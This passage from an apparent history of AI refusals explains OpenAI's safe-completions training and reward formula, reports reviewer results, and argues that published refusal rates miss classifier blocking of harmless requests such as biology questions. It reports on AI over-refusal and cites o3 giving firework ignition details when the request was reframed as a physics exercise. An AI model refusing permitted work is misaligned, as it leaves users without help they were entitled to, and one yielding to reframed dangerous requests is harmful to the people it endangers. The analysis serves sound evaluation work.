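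More recent technical work tries to make open refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers its wording towards an explanation and safe alternatives. The paper does not include an experiment on users, so it does not show whether people would like such answers as much as vague ones.

### Safe completions

OpenAI had already adopted a similar approach on a large scale with GPT-5. Its "safe completions" method trains a model to give the safe part of an answer and to be open about what it leaves out. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier training taught models to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. This made the models sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance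 when the question read like a physics exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. First, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. It then practises on many requests and receives a reward for each reply:

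r = h × s

The reward is a helpfulness score h multiplied by a safety score s, both from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing the task or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose full instructions for a dangerous task score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that openly leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness can't make up for a seriously unsafe reply.

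OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Three to five outside reviewers judged each pair of replies, which came from a set of 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which reply and didn't see OpenAI's safety rules.

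| Outside reviewers' judgments | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: replies judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled test: judged the more helpful reply | 30% | 53% |
| o3 against GPT-5 Thinking: replies judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 against GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful reply | 32% | 56% |

The controlled test is the better evidence for the method itself. Reviewers found the new replies much more helpful and at least as safe, and the share they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. But they were judging replies to other people's prompts, so their ratings do not show how the original users would have felt.

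Yuan and colleagues also had AI systems grade replies to about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled test, safe completions raised helpfulness by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless ones. Part of the large gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal one point, general safety information two, and a useful alternative three. The small gain is more relevant to the complaints in this history, because users were mostly angry about refusals of harmless requests.

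In the controlled test, the models were equally safe on 620 prompts related to biological risks, and the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. Of its replies graded unsafe, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled test also showed one setback, a slight increase in unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

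This method avoids the main problem with partial compliance, since the model is supposed to tell users what it has withheld. People may still like openly partial help less than a vague answer that looks complete. The closest equivalent in Zheng and colleagues' experiment was a refusal with an offer of related help, which participants rated lower than partial compliance.

### What refusal rates and benchmark scores leave out

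Users never see a model's safe completion, such as a careful partial answer, if a separate classifier blocks the request first. For the same reason, the refusal figures that companies publish do not fully reflect what users see.

In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts about subjects such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing. At launch, however, a filter around the model sent nearly all biology questions to Opus. The reported rates measured only the model's own refusals, so a biology student who relied on them would have expected a much less restricted product.

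Suppose a model refuses 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, and its classifier blocks 2% of harmless requests. Together they would stop about 201 harmless requests in every 10,000, but the model's published refusal rate would include only one of these. To describe what users will experience, a company needs to test the whole product with its classifiers on and report results separately for fields such as chemistry and security.

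Benchmark scores have a similar problem. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards, for some results in the card and Fable 5, which has them, for others. Testing without safeguards helps measure danger because it shows what an attacker could get by stealing the model or breaking its filters. But a customer deciding whether to pay for Fable needs the score with safeguards. Where the classifiers acted, Fable scored about as well as Opus 4.8, so in June the Opus score was the better guide to what a biologist would get from Fable.

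Anthropic labelled its results with the version it had tested, but some labels were wrong. On 11 June, two days after publication, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three parts of the card. Before then, readers would have taken results from Fable, the public model, for results from Mythos, the restricted one.

How safely a model responds can also depend on which product a person uses. Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and said it had largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on Claude's website. That change would not automatically protect people using other companies' apps.
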